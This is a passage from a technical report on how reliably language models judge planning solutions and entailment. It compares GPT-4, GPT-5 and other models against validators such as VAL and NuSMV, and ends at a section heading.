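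The solved percentages limit how many flawed first plans the judge could have accepted. The loop stops when the judge accepts a plan, so if a problem's first plan was flawed and its last plan was sound, the judge must have rejected the first. The number of flawed first plans it accepted therefore can't exceed the number of flawed last plans. On the smaller Blocksworld problems with voting, 50.2% of first plans and 10.7% of last plans were flawed, so the judge accepted at most 10.7/50.2, or 21%, of the flawed first plans. Without voting, the maximum is 29%. In the test by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted 38% of its own flawed plans.

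The ceiling is 17% for Logistics, 48% for the larger Blocksworld problems, and 83% for hard Logistics. The 83% ceiling is too high to be informative, because a plan that the judge rejected ten times counts the same as one it wrongly approved. These figures are rough because the share of sound first plans varies by one or two percentage points between runs.

For voting, the model judged each plan five times and the majority verdict counted. On the smaller Blocksworld problems, this narrowed the gap to VAL from six points to about two, which is within the margin of error. With misleading names, the loop did as well with voting as with VAL. This also suggests few false rejections, because rejecting sound plans would have lost many of the problems the model had solved on its first attempt.

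But a language model can match VAL's score without matching its judgements. With misleading names, about 62% of the problems remained unsolved whichever judge was used. VAL rejects every plan for those problems, but the language model could have approved a flawed plan for every one of them without changing the score. The solved percentages therefore don't show how often the model approves flawed plans, which an agent that acts on approved plans needs to know.

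### Which instructions mattered

Bohnet and colleagues also removed parts of the judge's prompt in tests on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks. The table starts with the barest prompt, and each row adds one thing to the row above, except the last, which increases the number of votes from two to five.

| Judge's prompt | First plan (%) | Last plan (%) | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
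| Verify the plan, reasoning step by step | 56.1 | 57.5 | 3,400 |
| Verify each action and omit none | 55.2 | 64.0 | 4,100 |
| Look up preconditions, check them, write the next state | 56.0 | 74.4 | 5,800 |
| Domain definition | 55.7 | 79.5 | 6,100 |
| Eight worked examples of judging | 56.2 | 79.7 | 6,300 |
| Two votes | 56.1 | 84.5 | 12,200 |
| Five votes | 57.1 | 84.6 | 14,000 |

Asking the judge in general terms to reason step by step barely helped. Most of the gain came from telling it exactly what to do for each action. The domain definition added about five points. The experimenters kept only worked examples whose verdicts agreed with an outside validator, but these examples added almost nothing.

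Two votes worked as well as five. Ties counted as rejections, so with two votes a plan passed only if both judgements were favourable. If false acceptances are the main problem, requiring a second favourable judgement can reduce them with little extra computation. But the second judgement can only catch errors that the first didn't share, and the two may share errors because they come from the same model.

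The number of model calls shows how the weaker prompts failed. Each round takes two calls, one to plan and one to judge. Under the barest prompt, the average problem took 1.7 rounds and 42.5% of the last plans were flawed, so the judge evidently approved bad plans early. With the full procedure and no voting, the average was just over three rounds.

The contribution of the extra attempts is harder to determine. All the prompts allowed ten revisions, and the barest prompt gained almost nothing from them, so allowing revisions is not enough by itself. But a stricter judge also causes more attempts, and Bohnet and colleagues don't report a run in which the model started over after each rejection without seeing the criticism. When Stechly and colleagues made that comparison with a sound verifier, independent attempts accounted for a good part of GPT-4's gain on Blocksworld. The gains Bohnet and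 colleagues report are therefore evidence that the judge could tell good plans from bad, but much weaker evidence that its explanations helped.

### Judging without planning

Tests that supply the plans avoid this problem. In one *ACPBench* task, the model is given a sequence of actions and must choose which of four descriptions fits: some action is malformed, some action is impossible, the sequence runs but misses the goal, or the plan works. To create sequences with an impossible action, Kokel and colleagues take a working plan and swap in an action whose preconditions fail. To create sequences that miss the goal, they replace the plan's ending with random possible actions. GPT-4o chose correctly only 52.5% of the time, its lowest score on any task in the collection, even with two examples and an instruction to reason step by step.

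Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, made a separate call to the model for each action, giving it only the rules in plain language, the current state and the action. On Blocksworld plans of at most five actions, GPT-4o's accuracy in judging whether a plan reached its goal rose from 88.7% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 also reached 100%.

The results were less impressive on yes-or-no validation questions from *ACPBench*, which cover other puzzles. Across the six puzzles Wu and Liu tested, GPT-4o's average score rose from 80% to 82%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 92% to 77%. The scores for individual puzzles are all multiples of ten, so each puzzle probably had only about ten questions, and the differences could be partly chance. Wu and Liu noticed that the models sometimes called valid sequences invalid. The benchmark's definition of "valid" may partly explain this, because it includes sequences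 whose actions are well formed but can't be carried out.

Newer models do better. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models with published weights on a harder version of *ACPBench*, where the model has to produce the answer itself. Qwen3.5-27B, small enough to run on a single powerful graphics card, scored 93.1% on validation. Scores on tasks that involve checking actions and working out the next state generally improved with larger models and longer written reasoning.

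### Training on the same check

If going through a plan action by action helps a judge, training a model to do it might help too. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025) tries this with a method called PDDL-Instruct. In the first phase, the model studies sound and flawed plans with explanations of why each action is or isn't possible. In the second, it writes plans as a chain of states and actions, VAL checks each step, and training penalises the errors VAL finds. VAL gives no feedback during the final test.

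The small model Llama-3-8B went from writing valid plans for 28% of problems to 94% on Blocksworld, from 11% to 79% on Logistics, and from 1% to 64% on Blocksworld with misleading names. GPT-4 improved by similar amounts. Specific feedback from VAL worked better than only "valid" or "invalid" in every comparison, by 15 points for Llama-3-8B on Blocksworld with misleading names.

These figures all measure how well the model writes plans. Training also penalises the model for wrongly predicting whether a plan is valid, so it had practice at judging, but Verma and colleagues report no accuracy for those predictions and leave self-verification to future work. A model can learn to write good plans without learning to recognise bad ones, particularly bad ones unlike its own. The results therefore support only the conclusion that practice at tracking preconditions and effects makes a model's plans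 valid more often, which isn't a reason to remove VAL.

### Is the judge simulating a validator?

One explanation for the DeepMind results is that the prompt gets the model to follow the same procedure as the program VAL. The ablations support this, since the instructions that spell out VAL's procedure produced most of the improvement. A model that follows the rules should also judge plans correctly despite misleading names, and this one apparently did.

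Bohnet and colleagues reproduce several judgements for a problem with five blocks, b1 to b5. One plan tries to pick up b2 while b3 is on top of it, and the judge rightly rejects it. But the judge also claims that b2 is not on the table, although the plan had put it there five actions earlier.

The judgement that ends in approval has a stranger slip. After the sixth action, the fact that b2 is on b5 disappears from the judge's written state and never comes back. The goal requires that fact, so a program working from the written state would have reported that the goal was not reached. The judge nevertheless lists it in its conclusion and approves the plan. The verdict is correct, because b2 really is on b5, but the judge must have got this from somewhere other than its latest record of the state. (The plan also lifts a block and puts it straight back. That makes it wasteful without making it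 invalid.)

Wu and Liu sorted the errors in their experiments and found similar lapses. The models changed facts that an action doesn't affect or failed to update facts that it does. When an action affected two blocks, they sometimes updated only one. They also ignored stated preconditions or invented new ones, and GPT-4o-mini was especially prone to inventing them.

A problem's wording affects a language model more than it would affect a program. Bohnet and colleagues compared problems written in PDDL with the same kind of problems written in English, using prompts adapted from the earlier GPT-4 work. With step-by-step reasoning, the loop raised Gemini 1.5 Pro from 39.2% to 65.0% in PDDL, but only from 20.3% to 29.7% in English. Part of that gap comes from planning and part from judging, and neither part should exist if the model were simply applying the rules. The low English scores also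 suggest that the newer model alone does not explain why these results differ from GPT-4's.

The small loss from removing the domain definition also suggests that the judge simulates the plan imperfectly, helped by what it remembers and by rereading the plan. Blocksworld appears in many textbooks and papers, so a model can recall its rules when the prompt omits them. This approach was enough to reach a low error rate on short puzzles, but it lacks the consistency that makes VAL useful, since a missing fact always changes VAL's result in the same way.

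### What a list of subgoals leaves out

The procedure needs a complete starting state, a goal made of checkable facts, and the preconditions and effects of every action. Puzzles come with all of these, but a list of subgoals usually comes with at most a goal. For example, "Find a suitable room" in a meeting scheduler doesn't specify what must be true before someone looks for a room, or whether the room will still be free once everyone has sent their timetables. If the effects are missing, the judge can't work out the next state.

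A decomposition may also leave its subgoals unordered, which makes the plan harder to check. Five subgoals can be completed in 120 different orders, and checking one order will not reveal a conflict that occurs only in another.

Someone could write down the missing information, but deciding what to include is an old problem in artificial intelligence. Wu and Liu explain that most real-world actions depend on so many preconditions that listing them all is hardly possible, which researchers call the qualification problem. Language models also make mistakes when they write this information. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that model-written PDDL usually has correct syntax, but on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of it had the right meaning, so a judge could check every action correctly against the wrong rules.

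Huang and colleagues found a related weakness even when the rules were complete. They asked models to identify landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every successful plan. A judge that can recognise landmarks could use them to notice when a list of subgoals omits something essential. Qwen3.5-27B scored 93.1% on validation, but 53.8% on landmarks and only 6.9% on a task about which actions can ever become possible. Larger models and longer reasoning helped little with questions of this kind. The study did not include the strongest commercial models, which may do better.

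## GPT-5's direct verdict against translation into a model checker

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) found that asking a language model directly whether a plan is valid gave better verdicts than having it translate the plan into a formal language for a program to check. This held for both OpenAI models tested, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5, with the same plans used for both methods. Translation had seemed sensible because programs such as VAL avoid the slips that language models make when they track a plan in writing.

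### How a written plan becomes something a program can check

The program was NuSMV, a model checker. It takes a description of a system and a statement about how the system should behave, then looks for a run that violates the statement. The description is a Kripke structure, made up of a set of states S, the starting states S₀, the permitted steps R between states, and a labelling L that lists the facts true in each state.

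The language model received a problem and a plan in English, with one worked example of a translation. It had to produce the NuSMV description in four steps:

1. Turn each fact into a variable that is true or false.
2. Set the variables to their starting values.
3. Turn each action into a rule for updating the variables. The action's preconditions become a guard, which must hold for the update to happen.
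4. Add a variable called "stage" that counts through the plan, so that the actions happen in order.

In the three-block puzzle from the previous section, red starts on blue, and the repaired plan puts red on the table before placing blue on green.

| Stage | Action | Guard | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Take red off blue | red is on blue, red is clear, hand is empty | hand holds red, blue is clear |
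| 1 | Put red on the table | hand holds red | red is on the table, hand is empty |
| 2 | Pick up blue | blue is on the table, blue is clear, hand is empty | hand holds blue |
| 3 | Place blue on green | hand holds blue, green is clear | blue is on green, hand is empty |
| 4 | None | | nothing changes from here on |

The model also had to write the goal in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about what happens over time. The formula is F(goal), where F means "eventually", as ◇ does in the railway example. For this puzzle, the formula is F(blue is on green).

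NuSMV can then search for a counterexample of up to k steps by building one long formula:

Init(s₀) ∧ Trans(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬Prop(s₀, …, sₖ)

A run satisfies this formula when it begins in a starting state, follows the rules at every step and violates the property. Van Lamsweerde's railway counterexample had the same form, with the domain and the subgoals in place of the starting state and the rules. A run violates "eventually" only if it continues forever without reaching the goal, which is why the last stage in the table repeats. The plan fixes every step, so there is only one run to examine, and NuSMV's check is about as simple as VAL's.

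### What "eventually" leaves out

F(goal) can be true even when the plan is invalid. Suppose the plan has a fifth action that takes blue off green again. The final state no longer satisfies the goal, so VAL would reject the plan. But blue was on green at an earlier stage, so F(blue is on green) is true. A formula that requires the goal to hold at the last stage would fix this.

Guards can cause a similar problem. Suppose a plan starts by trying to pick up blue while red is still on it, then continues with the four actions in the table. The plan is invalid because its first action is impossible. But if the stage counter advances when a guard fails, the model checker skips that action, the other four succeed, and the goal is reached. To prevent this, the translation has to halt the plan at a failed guard. Ramani and colleagues describe guards on the updates but not what happens to the counter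 when one fails.

In both cases NuSMV would run correctly but accept an invalid plan. GPT-5's results suggest that this rarely happened in the experiment, either because its translations covered such cases or because the test set had few of them.

### The results and the errors behind them

The plans came from PlanBench, a collection of planning problems that Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023. Ramani and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall, and the error rates in the last two columns below are calculated from their figures. Plans whose translations NuSMV could not read counted as undecided and are excluded from the accuracy and error rates.

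| Model and route | Accuracy (%) | Undecided (%) | Sound plans rejected (%) | Flawed plans accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct | 99.59 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5, translated | 95.89 | 6.87 | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 80.37 | 0 | 32.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o, translated | 52.06 | 34.61 | 54.5 | 39.7 |

GPT-4o's direct verdicts illustrate how the error rates are calculated. It accepted 40.40% of the plans as valid, with a precision of 97%, so 39.19% of all plans were both sound and accepted. Its recall was 67.99%, so sound plans made up 39.19/0.6799, or 57.64%, of the set. The sound plans it rejected were therefore 18.45% of the set, or 32% of all sound plans. The flawed plans it accepted were 1.21% of the set, or 2.9% of the 42.36% that were flawed. GPT-5's direct figures give the same share of sound plans.

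Out of 1,000 such plans, GPT-5 would give about 4 wrong verdicts when asked directly. With translation, it would give about 39 wrong verdicts and leave 69 plans undecided. Translation also took three times as long.

GPT-4o's translations barely helped NuSMV distinguish sound plans from flawed ones. NuSMV approved 45.5% of the sound plans and 39.7% of the flawed ones. About 56% of the decided plans were sound, so approving all of them would have been more accurate than using the model checker.

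For an agent that acts only on approved plans, GPT-5's two routes are closer than the accuracy figures suggest. Precision was 99.65% for direct verdicts and 99.44% with translation, so an approved plan was almost certainly sound either way. The main cost of translation was in good plans lost. If undecided plans count as not approved, about one sound plan in eight failed to get through, compared with about one in 300 for the direct verdict. Some users would happily pay that price for fewer bad approvals, but they would not have got fewer. Translation produced about 3 false acceptances per 1,000 plans and the direct verdict about 2. (The paper doesn't give the number of plans, and with rates this low the difference could come down to a single plan.)

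### A checker is exact about the translation

The model checker did worse because it checks the translation, which can be wrong. Suppose the language model's translation omits the fact that taking red off blue leaves blue clear. The guard at stage 2 then fails, blue never leaves the table, and NuSMV correctly reports that the translated system never reaches the goal, even though the original plan does. The opposite error can occur with the flawed plan from the previous section, which puts red on green and then calls for putting blue there too. If the translation omits the guard "green is clear", the last update goes through and NuSMV reports that the goal is reached.

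The first kind of error is probably more common. A sound plan needs every action to work, so one missing fact can stop it, whereas a flawed plan usually stays flawed whichever fact is missing. GPT-5's figures fit this, with 6.7% of sound plans rejected and 0.7% of flawed ones accepted. GPT-4o's figures don't, perhaps because its translations often omitted guards or skipped impossible actions, but Ramani and colleagues don't break the errors down.

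Huang and colleagues found an even larger loss in a different setting. They tested two models this way, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-12B, and both scored 93.1% on plan validation when they reasoned in ordinary text. When the models had to write a Python program that encoded the problem and worked through its states, Qwen fell to 55.4% and Gemma to 28.5%. Across all eight kinds of planning question in the study, Qwen's program explored the states correctly for 325 of 1,040 questions, and all 325 final answers were right. Most of the other programs that Huang and colleagues classified ran but had encoded the problem or explored its states incorrectly. For 35.3% of the questions, Gemma never produced a program that ran.

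Translating single requirements into temporal logic goes wrong in similar ways. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) gave GPT-4o 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. The model identified 98.5% of the basic statements the formulas needed but had trouble combining them. In one example, it joined conditions with "and" where the requirement had an "if … then", and later versions of the formula built on that mistake. *U-Define* (2026), which describes a planning tool that contains a model checker, classifies such mistakes as errors in the temporal operators (such as "always" instead of "eventually"), in the facts, or in the logical symbols.

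Any of these mistakes can occur without an error message. *LTLGuard* (2026) measured how often language models write formulas that a program can read and how often they write formulas with the right meaning. Without extra help, the best of four compact models wrote readable formulas 95.7% of the time and correct ones 68.5% of the time. Another model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, improved from 31.4% correct to 67.1% with aids such as relevant examples and a grammar that blocks unreadable output. With those aids, 92.8% of its formulas were readable, so a checker would have accepted about a quarter of all its formulas even though they had the wrong meaning.

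Ramani and colleagues made one attempt at each translation. If NuSMV can't read a translation, a second attempt could use NuSMV's error message, which might resolve much of the 6.87% of plans left undecided with GPT-5. NuSMV gives no such message when a translation is readable but has the wrong meaning.

Translation has been improving. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) found that leading models routinely translated informal goals for testing video games with high correctness, though subtle errors remained. But a goal is only one part of a planning problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks.

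### What the guarantee covers

Ramani and colleagues interpret their results more favourably. They conclude that GPT-5 can produce a candidate formal model without a significant loss in performance, and that the results show the value of formal verification over direct verdicts, which lack formal guarantees. The first conclusion is hard to reconcile with their table, in which the error rate among decided plans rose tenfold, from 0.41% to 4.11%, and another 7% of plans got no verdict.

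The second claim is right about what a direct verdict lacks, but NuSMV's guarantee that the plan eventually reaches the goal holds only if the translation is faithful. The experiment didn't independently establish that the translations were faithful, and the paper reports that some of GPT-5's passed verification without fully reflecting the plan's intent. The 95.89% therefore measures agreement with the benchmark's labels, not how many translations were correct. A wrong translation can still lead to the right verdict, as GPT-4's wrong sums did in Game of 24.

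A better argument for formal checking is that the translation can be inspected. Someone who doubts GPT-5's "valid" has only its explanation to examine, while someone who doubts NuSMV's can read the guards and updates one at a time, correct a mistake and run the check again. The benefit grows if many plans share the same rules. In LLM-Modulo, an expert corrects the domain description once and the program uses it for every plan. Ramani and colleagues had the model translate everything again for each plan, which gave it a new opportunity to get the rules wrong every time. Their result counts against unreviewed, one-off translation and says much less about a translation that an expert has corrected. (No review of this kind can vouch for a false assumption about the world that the original and the translation share, and a machine-checked mathematical proof likewise establishes only the statement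 someone formalised.)

Agents could also use both routes and accept a plan only when both approve it. Whether this would help depends on how often both routes make the same mistake. The published totals don't show how often the two routes disagreed about a plan.

### Short plans and a yes-or-no answer

GPT-5's 99.59% is by far the best result for a judge in this report so far, but the test was easy in several respects. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and that the best plans for them have at most 16 actions. The prompt includes every rule. The collection has been public since 2023, so GPT-5 may have seen the problems in training. If so, its direct verdicts probably benefited more than its translations, since memorised problems and verdicts don't help much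 with writing NuSMV code.

Ramani and colleagues ran GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, which limits how much the model works out before answering. This may also have held the translations back. A run at high effort could narrow the gap considerably, because the direct verdict had almost no room to improve and the translations had plenty.

The original PlanBench task asks why a plan fails, and Ramani and colleagues reduced it to valid or invalid. That simplification usually makes a judge look better. Across the models that Huang and colleagues tested, average accuracy was 45.5% when the model had to name the faulty action and about 71% on yes-or-no questions. Guessing could account for nearly all of that gap, because a model that names the faulty action 45.5% of the time and guesses at random otherwise would score about 73% on yes-or-no questions.

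Guessing can't explain a score of 99.59%, though. Inventing faults, as GPT-4 did, can't explain it either, because a judge that invents faults will also find them in sound plans, and GPT-5 rejected only one sound plan in about 300. So its rejections were probably based on real faults, even though the experimenters didn't ask it to name them.

### Naming the faulty action

Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) provide a stricter test in *ACPBench Hard*, the harder version of their earlier collection. In its validation task, the model reads a sequence of actions and gives the position of the first impossible one. The task has 130 questions, ten from each of 13 planning domains, including Blocksworld, logistics and rovers that collect rock samples.

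The best score was 78%, from o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model that writes out long chains of working before it answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with published weights, scored 70%, GPT-4o 62% and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 53%. OpenAI's larger o1-preview scored only 26%, but 86% of its wrong answers were off by exactly one position, some too early and some too late. Counting those answers as correct would raise its score to about 90%. It seems to have found roughly where the plan broke and then miscounted the position.

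The length limits also make these scores hard to interpret. Kokel and colleagues capped answers at 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 4,000 for the GPT-OSS models. These limits are low for reasoning models. Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 93.1% on the same task, had up to 32,768 tokens for its first response. That later result is the better guide to what reasoning models can do, although it reflects a newer model as well as a higher limit.

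Every sequence in the validation task contains an impossible action, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how often a model rejects a sound plan. The task also has no plans that can be carried out in full but miss the goal.

Performance can vary widely between domains. Wu and Liu report that GPT-4o's scores on the multiple-choice validation questions in the original *ACPBench* were 100% on one puzzle, 90% on another, and between 30% and 40% on the other four. These figures are rough because there are so few questions per puzzle, but the spread is too wide to be only noise.

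### Longer plans and disguised names

The best evidence on long plans comes from much smaller models. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) from scratch to label plans as correct or incorrect. They trained them on plans of up to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200.

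The results depended on how the actions work. In some domains, every effect of an action must change something. For example, an action can add a red ball to a bag only if the bag has no red ball. Each fact is then added and removed in alternation, so the model can tell whether it holds now by counting how often the plan added and removed it. Sarrof and colleagues prove that transformers can learn this method and, under an idealised account of training, extend it to longer plans. In the experiments, accuracy on these domains stayed high for plans of up to 200 actions.

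Counting fails if an action can have no effect. If a plan adds red to the bag twice and then removes all the red balls, additions outnumber removals two to one, but the bag has no red in it. The model has to find the last action that mattered, and accuracy fell as plans grew longer. Conditional effects, which depend on the current state, were harder still. In a puzzle where pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off, the models did no better than chance on long plans. When the experimenters rewrote the same puzzle with a separate action for every combination of lights, the models judged long plans almost perfectly.

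Blocksworld belongs to the easier class, because each of its actions changes every fact it affects. Success there may not carry over to domains in which an action sometimes does nothing. But these small models gave their verdicts without writing out any working. GPT-5 can write out the state after each action, so it doesn't need a counting shortcut. The theory therefore applies most directly to models that must answer immediately.

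For large models, the results on long plans and disguised names mostly concern writing plans rather than judging them. Corrêa and colleagues report that GPT-5 solved 205 of 360 new planning problems, and 152 when random strings replaced all the names, with VAL checking the plans. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) also used VAL to check very long Blocksworld plans from Gemini 3 Pro. These models must be able to track a state over hundreds of actions at least sometimes. The scores don't show whether they would detect one impossible action in someone else's 200-step plan, or how often they would reject a sound plan. Sarrof and colleagues say that few researchers have studied plan verification.

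With a good translation of the domain's rules, the model checker might also become more reliable than the direct verdict on long plans. A language model judging a plan directly has more chances to make a mistake with each added action, while NuSMV doesn't become more error-prone as plans get longer. The rules are also no harder to translate for a plan of 200 actions than for one of ten. The experiment by Ramani and colleagues doesn't show at what length, if any, the model checker would become more reliable.

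## Judging whether premises together support a conclusion

Puzzles come with complete rules, so a program such as VAL can check whether a plan succeeds. No program can do the same for an argument in ordinary English, and careful people disagree about which arguments succeed. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, wrote detailed rules for deciding whether a set of statements jointly supports another. They applied the rules to about 1,000 examples, a collection called RDTE (Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment), and tested language models against the results.

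Each example has a question, a hypothesis (one possible answer, written as a statement) and two or three premises. The annotator decides whether, given the question, proving the premises would be enough to prove the hypothesis. The hypothesis corresponds to the goal of a decomposition and the premises to its subgoals, although here they are all statements of fact.

### Four ratings and three formal conditions

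Informal logic is the study of arguments in everyday language. Since the 1970s many of its practitioners have judged arguments by three criteria: relevance, acceptability and sufficiency. Weir and colleagues turned each into a rating from 1 to 5 and added a fourth for redundancy.

| Rating | What the annotator considers | Closest formal notion |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does this premise, taken alone, lend the hypothesis any support? | Contribution |
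| Acceptability | Is this premise true? | None, since entailment concerns what follows if the premises hold |
| Redundancy | Does this premise add anything to the others? | Minimality |
| Sufficiency | Do the premises together give enough reason to believe the hypothesis? | Sufficiency (completeness) |

Consistency has no rating of its own, though premises that are all true can't contradict each other.

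The philosopher J. Anthony Blair, who helped devise the three criteria, regards sufficiency as a placeholder for whatever standard suits the occasion. Weir and colleagues set their standard with a checklist of more than 30 questions, many of which make the sufficiency rating depend on the other three ratings. Ratings of 4 and 5 count as sufficient. A false premise limits the rating to 3, even if the argument would otherwise be perfect, and a premise that restates the hypothesis limits it to 2.

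The rating can therefore differ from logical sufficiency. In one example from the instructions for GPT-4, the hypothesis is that the Moon and Earth are two objects. The premises are that the Earth is an object, that the Moon is an object, and that two objects can exert gravitational force on each other. The first two premises are enough to support the hypothesis, and adding a third can't change that. But the third is irrelevant, so the example gets a 3 and would count as insufficient.

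### Erosion and the Grand Canyon

One published item starts from a school science question about which process best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. The options are folding, erosion, deposition and sedimentation. The hypothesis is that erosion best explains it, and a language model proposed three premises:

- Changes in the Grand Canyon's landscape include becoming wider.
- Erosion is one of the processes that can change a landscape.
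- The Grand Canyon is a landscape.

All three premises are true, and so is the hypothesis. The annotators still gave the set a 2 for sufficiency because nothing in it connects erosion to the widening. Erosion could have deepened the canyon while folding widened it, and every premise would still be true. This is the same kind of counterexample as the train that rolls back.

The third premise got only a 3 for relevance, since removing it hardly weakens the argument. A formal proof might well need it to establish that the canyon is a landscape, because the second premise is about landscapes in general.

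A better set of premises might be that wind and water wear away the canyon's walls, that wearing away rock is erosion, and that a canyon gets wider as its walls wear away. These premises still don't rule out the other three options, but under the checklist, annotators should ignore the word "best" in such questions.

### A thousand decompositions, most of them flawed

GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote the decompositions, 267 based on ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions, and 775 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The hypotheses included right answers, intermediate statements on the way to a right answer, and wrong answers chosen because GPT-4 considered them closest to correct. The annotators rated the truth of premises only for the science questions, because HotpotQA involves facts few people know, such as an obscure actor's year of birth.

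Only 27% of the decompositions scored 4 or 5. About half (49%) contained an irrelevant premise and 36% a redundant one. Among the science items, 28% contained a false premise.

The 27% doesn't measure how often a model's premises logically entail its conclusion, because the checklist also fails decompositions for false, circular or irrelevant premises and passes some that leave a small gap. Wrong answers lower the figure further, since true premises can't establish a false conclusion. None of the science decompositions for wrong answers passed, but a judge that could identify the right answers could have rejected all of them without reading the premises, much as a program could score well on SNLI by reading only the second sentence.

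### How far careful people agree

Four of the paper's authors developed the checklist by working through several examples together, then rated the rest separately, with two people on each item. The two raters agreed 79% of the time, compared with 70% and 61% in two earlier collections whose instructions were mostly just to judge whether the reasoning went wrong.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

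α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed rate of disagreement and Dₑ the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. RDTE's alpha is 0.53, against 0.34 and 0.31 for the earlier collections. Suppose that each annotator accepted a third of the items. Two people accepting a third at random would disagree on 2 × ⅓ × ⅔, or 44%, of them. The RDTE annotators disagreed on 21%, and 1 − 0.21/0.444 gives 0.53. So the checklist removed about half of the disagreement that chance would produce. (James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, warns that an uneven mix of labels affects such measures, so comparisons between collections are only approximate.)

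The 79% agreement between RDTE's annotators is probably too low a limit on how often a judge can be right. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) proposed that agreement between annotators roughly limits how well a program can do. But RDTE's annotators discussed every item on which their ratings fell on opposite sides of the pass mark, and Weir and colleagues attribute the vast majority of disagreements to slips, such as overlooking a point on the checklist. If each annotator independently slipped on 12% of items, the two would disagree on about 21%, as they did, but both would be wrong on only 1.4%. Discussion could then produce labels that are almost all correct by the checklist, and a judge could match far more than 79% of them.

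Programs have exceeded the usual level of agreement between people on other tasks. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports this for brain recordings labelled by a single team, and explains that a model can learn to reproduce that team's judgement.

But a judge that learns one team's rules may disagree with people who use a different standard. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) had three models judge whether sources supported claims. The models agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with another on 80% to 90%, though the two annotators labelled different samples. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims as unsupported that the second annotator accepted. Models can therefore agree with people more closely on whether an argument passes a checklist than on whether its premises suffice, because people judge sufficiency by different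 standards.

### GPT-4 and a small model trained on its labels

Weir and colleagues scored judges by F₀.₅, which combines precision P and recall R but gives precision more weight:

F₀.₅ = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

On the HotpotQA items, for instance, GPT-4 had a precision of 0.49 and a recall of 0.74, which gives a combined score of 0.53. The table shows all figures as percentages. The first row shows what a program would score if it accepted every item, assuming 27% of the items in each part were sound.

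| Judge | Science: precision | Recall | F₀.₅ | HotpotQA: precision | Recall | F₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 27 | 100 | 32 | 27 | 100 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, rules and examples | 31 | 97 | 36 | 30 | 95 | 35 |
| GPT-4, rules only | 59 | 57 | 58 | 47 | 60 | 49 |
| GPT-4, rules and examples | 55 | 90 | 59 | 49 | 74 | 53 |
| Small model trained on GPT-4's labels | 68 | 57 | 66 | 56 | 56 | 56 |

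These models date from 2023 or earlier. ChatGPT did little better than a judge that accepts everything. Assuming the same share of sound items, GPT-4 with examples accepted roughly 27% of flawed science decompositions and rejected 10% of sound ones, while on HotpotQA it accepted about 28% and rejected 26%. An annotator who misjudged 12% of items would score about 76, so even the best model fell well short of a careful person.

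GPT-4's scores also depend on the threshold for acceptance. A human rating of 4 or 5 counts as sufficient, but in the table only a 5 from GPT-4 does. When the experimenters also counted its 4s, GPT-4 with examples accepted every sound science decomposition, but its precision fell to 49%. It evidently gave 4s more freely than people did, even though the prompt described it as rarely giving a 5. Weir and colleagues reported results for the threshold that scored better on the test itself, which probably overstates GPT-4's performance a little.

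The small model is a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that needs little enough compute to run hundreds of times per question. GPT-4 rated about 24,000 decompositions for each part, and the experimenters trained RoBERTa on most of them. Weir and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's lead to higher precision (68% against GPT-4's 55%), which came with lower recall (57% against 90%). These figures cover only the science items, and GPT-4 had examples in this comparison.

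However, GPT-4 was given only the rules when it produced the training labels, and with that prompt its recall on science items was also 57%. RoBERTa therefore matched GPT-4's recall on these items, and its precision was nine points higher. On HotpotQA, RoBERTa's precision was also nine points higher than GPT-4's, but its recall was four points lower. The gains in precision are possibly because some of GPT-4's errors were random and averaged out over thousands of training labels. But the science part has only about 70 sound decompositions, so each recall figure could be off by about ten points, or more if it is near 50%.

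Scores depend at least as much on the test items as on the judge. With a simpler prompt that asked whether the conclusion reasonably follows, GPT-4 scored 83 on BaRDa, an earlier collection, but 44 and 48 on the two parts of RDTE. BaRDa excludes items on which annotators disagreed, and it draws on collections in which most items were labelled valid. RDTE keeps difficult items, and its labels follow a stricter rule than the one in that prompt.

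GPT-4o also erred towards accepting entailment on medical records. *FactEHR* (2024) compared the model's verdicts with those of clinical experts on 1,036 pairs of statements. The model missed 4% of the entailments the experts recognised but accepted 35% of the pairs they rejected. Its precision was still 86%, because about 70% of the pairs were entailments.

### What a stricter judge did for a search program

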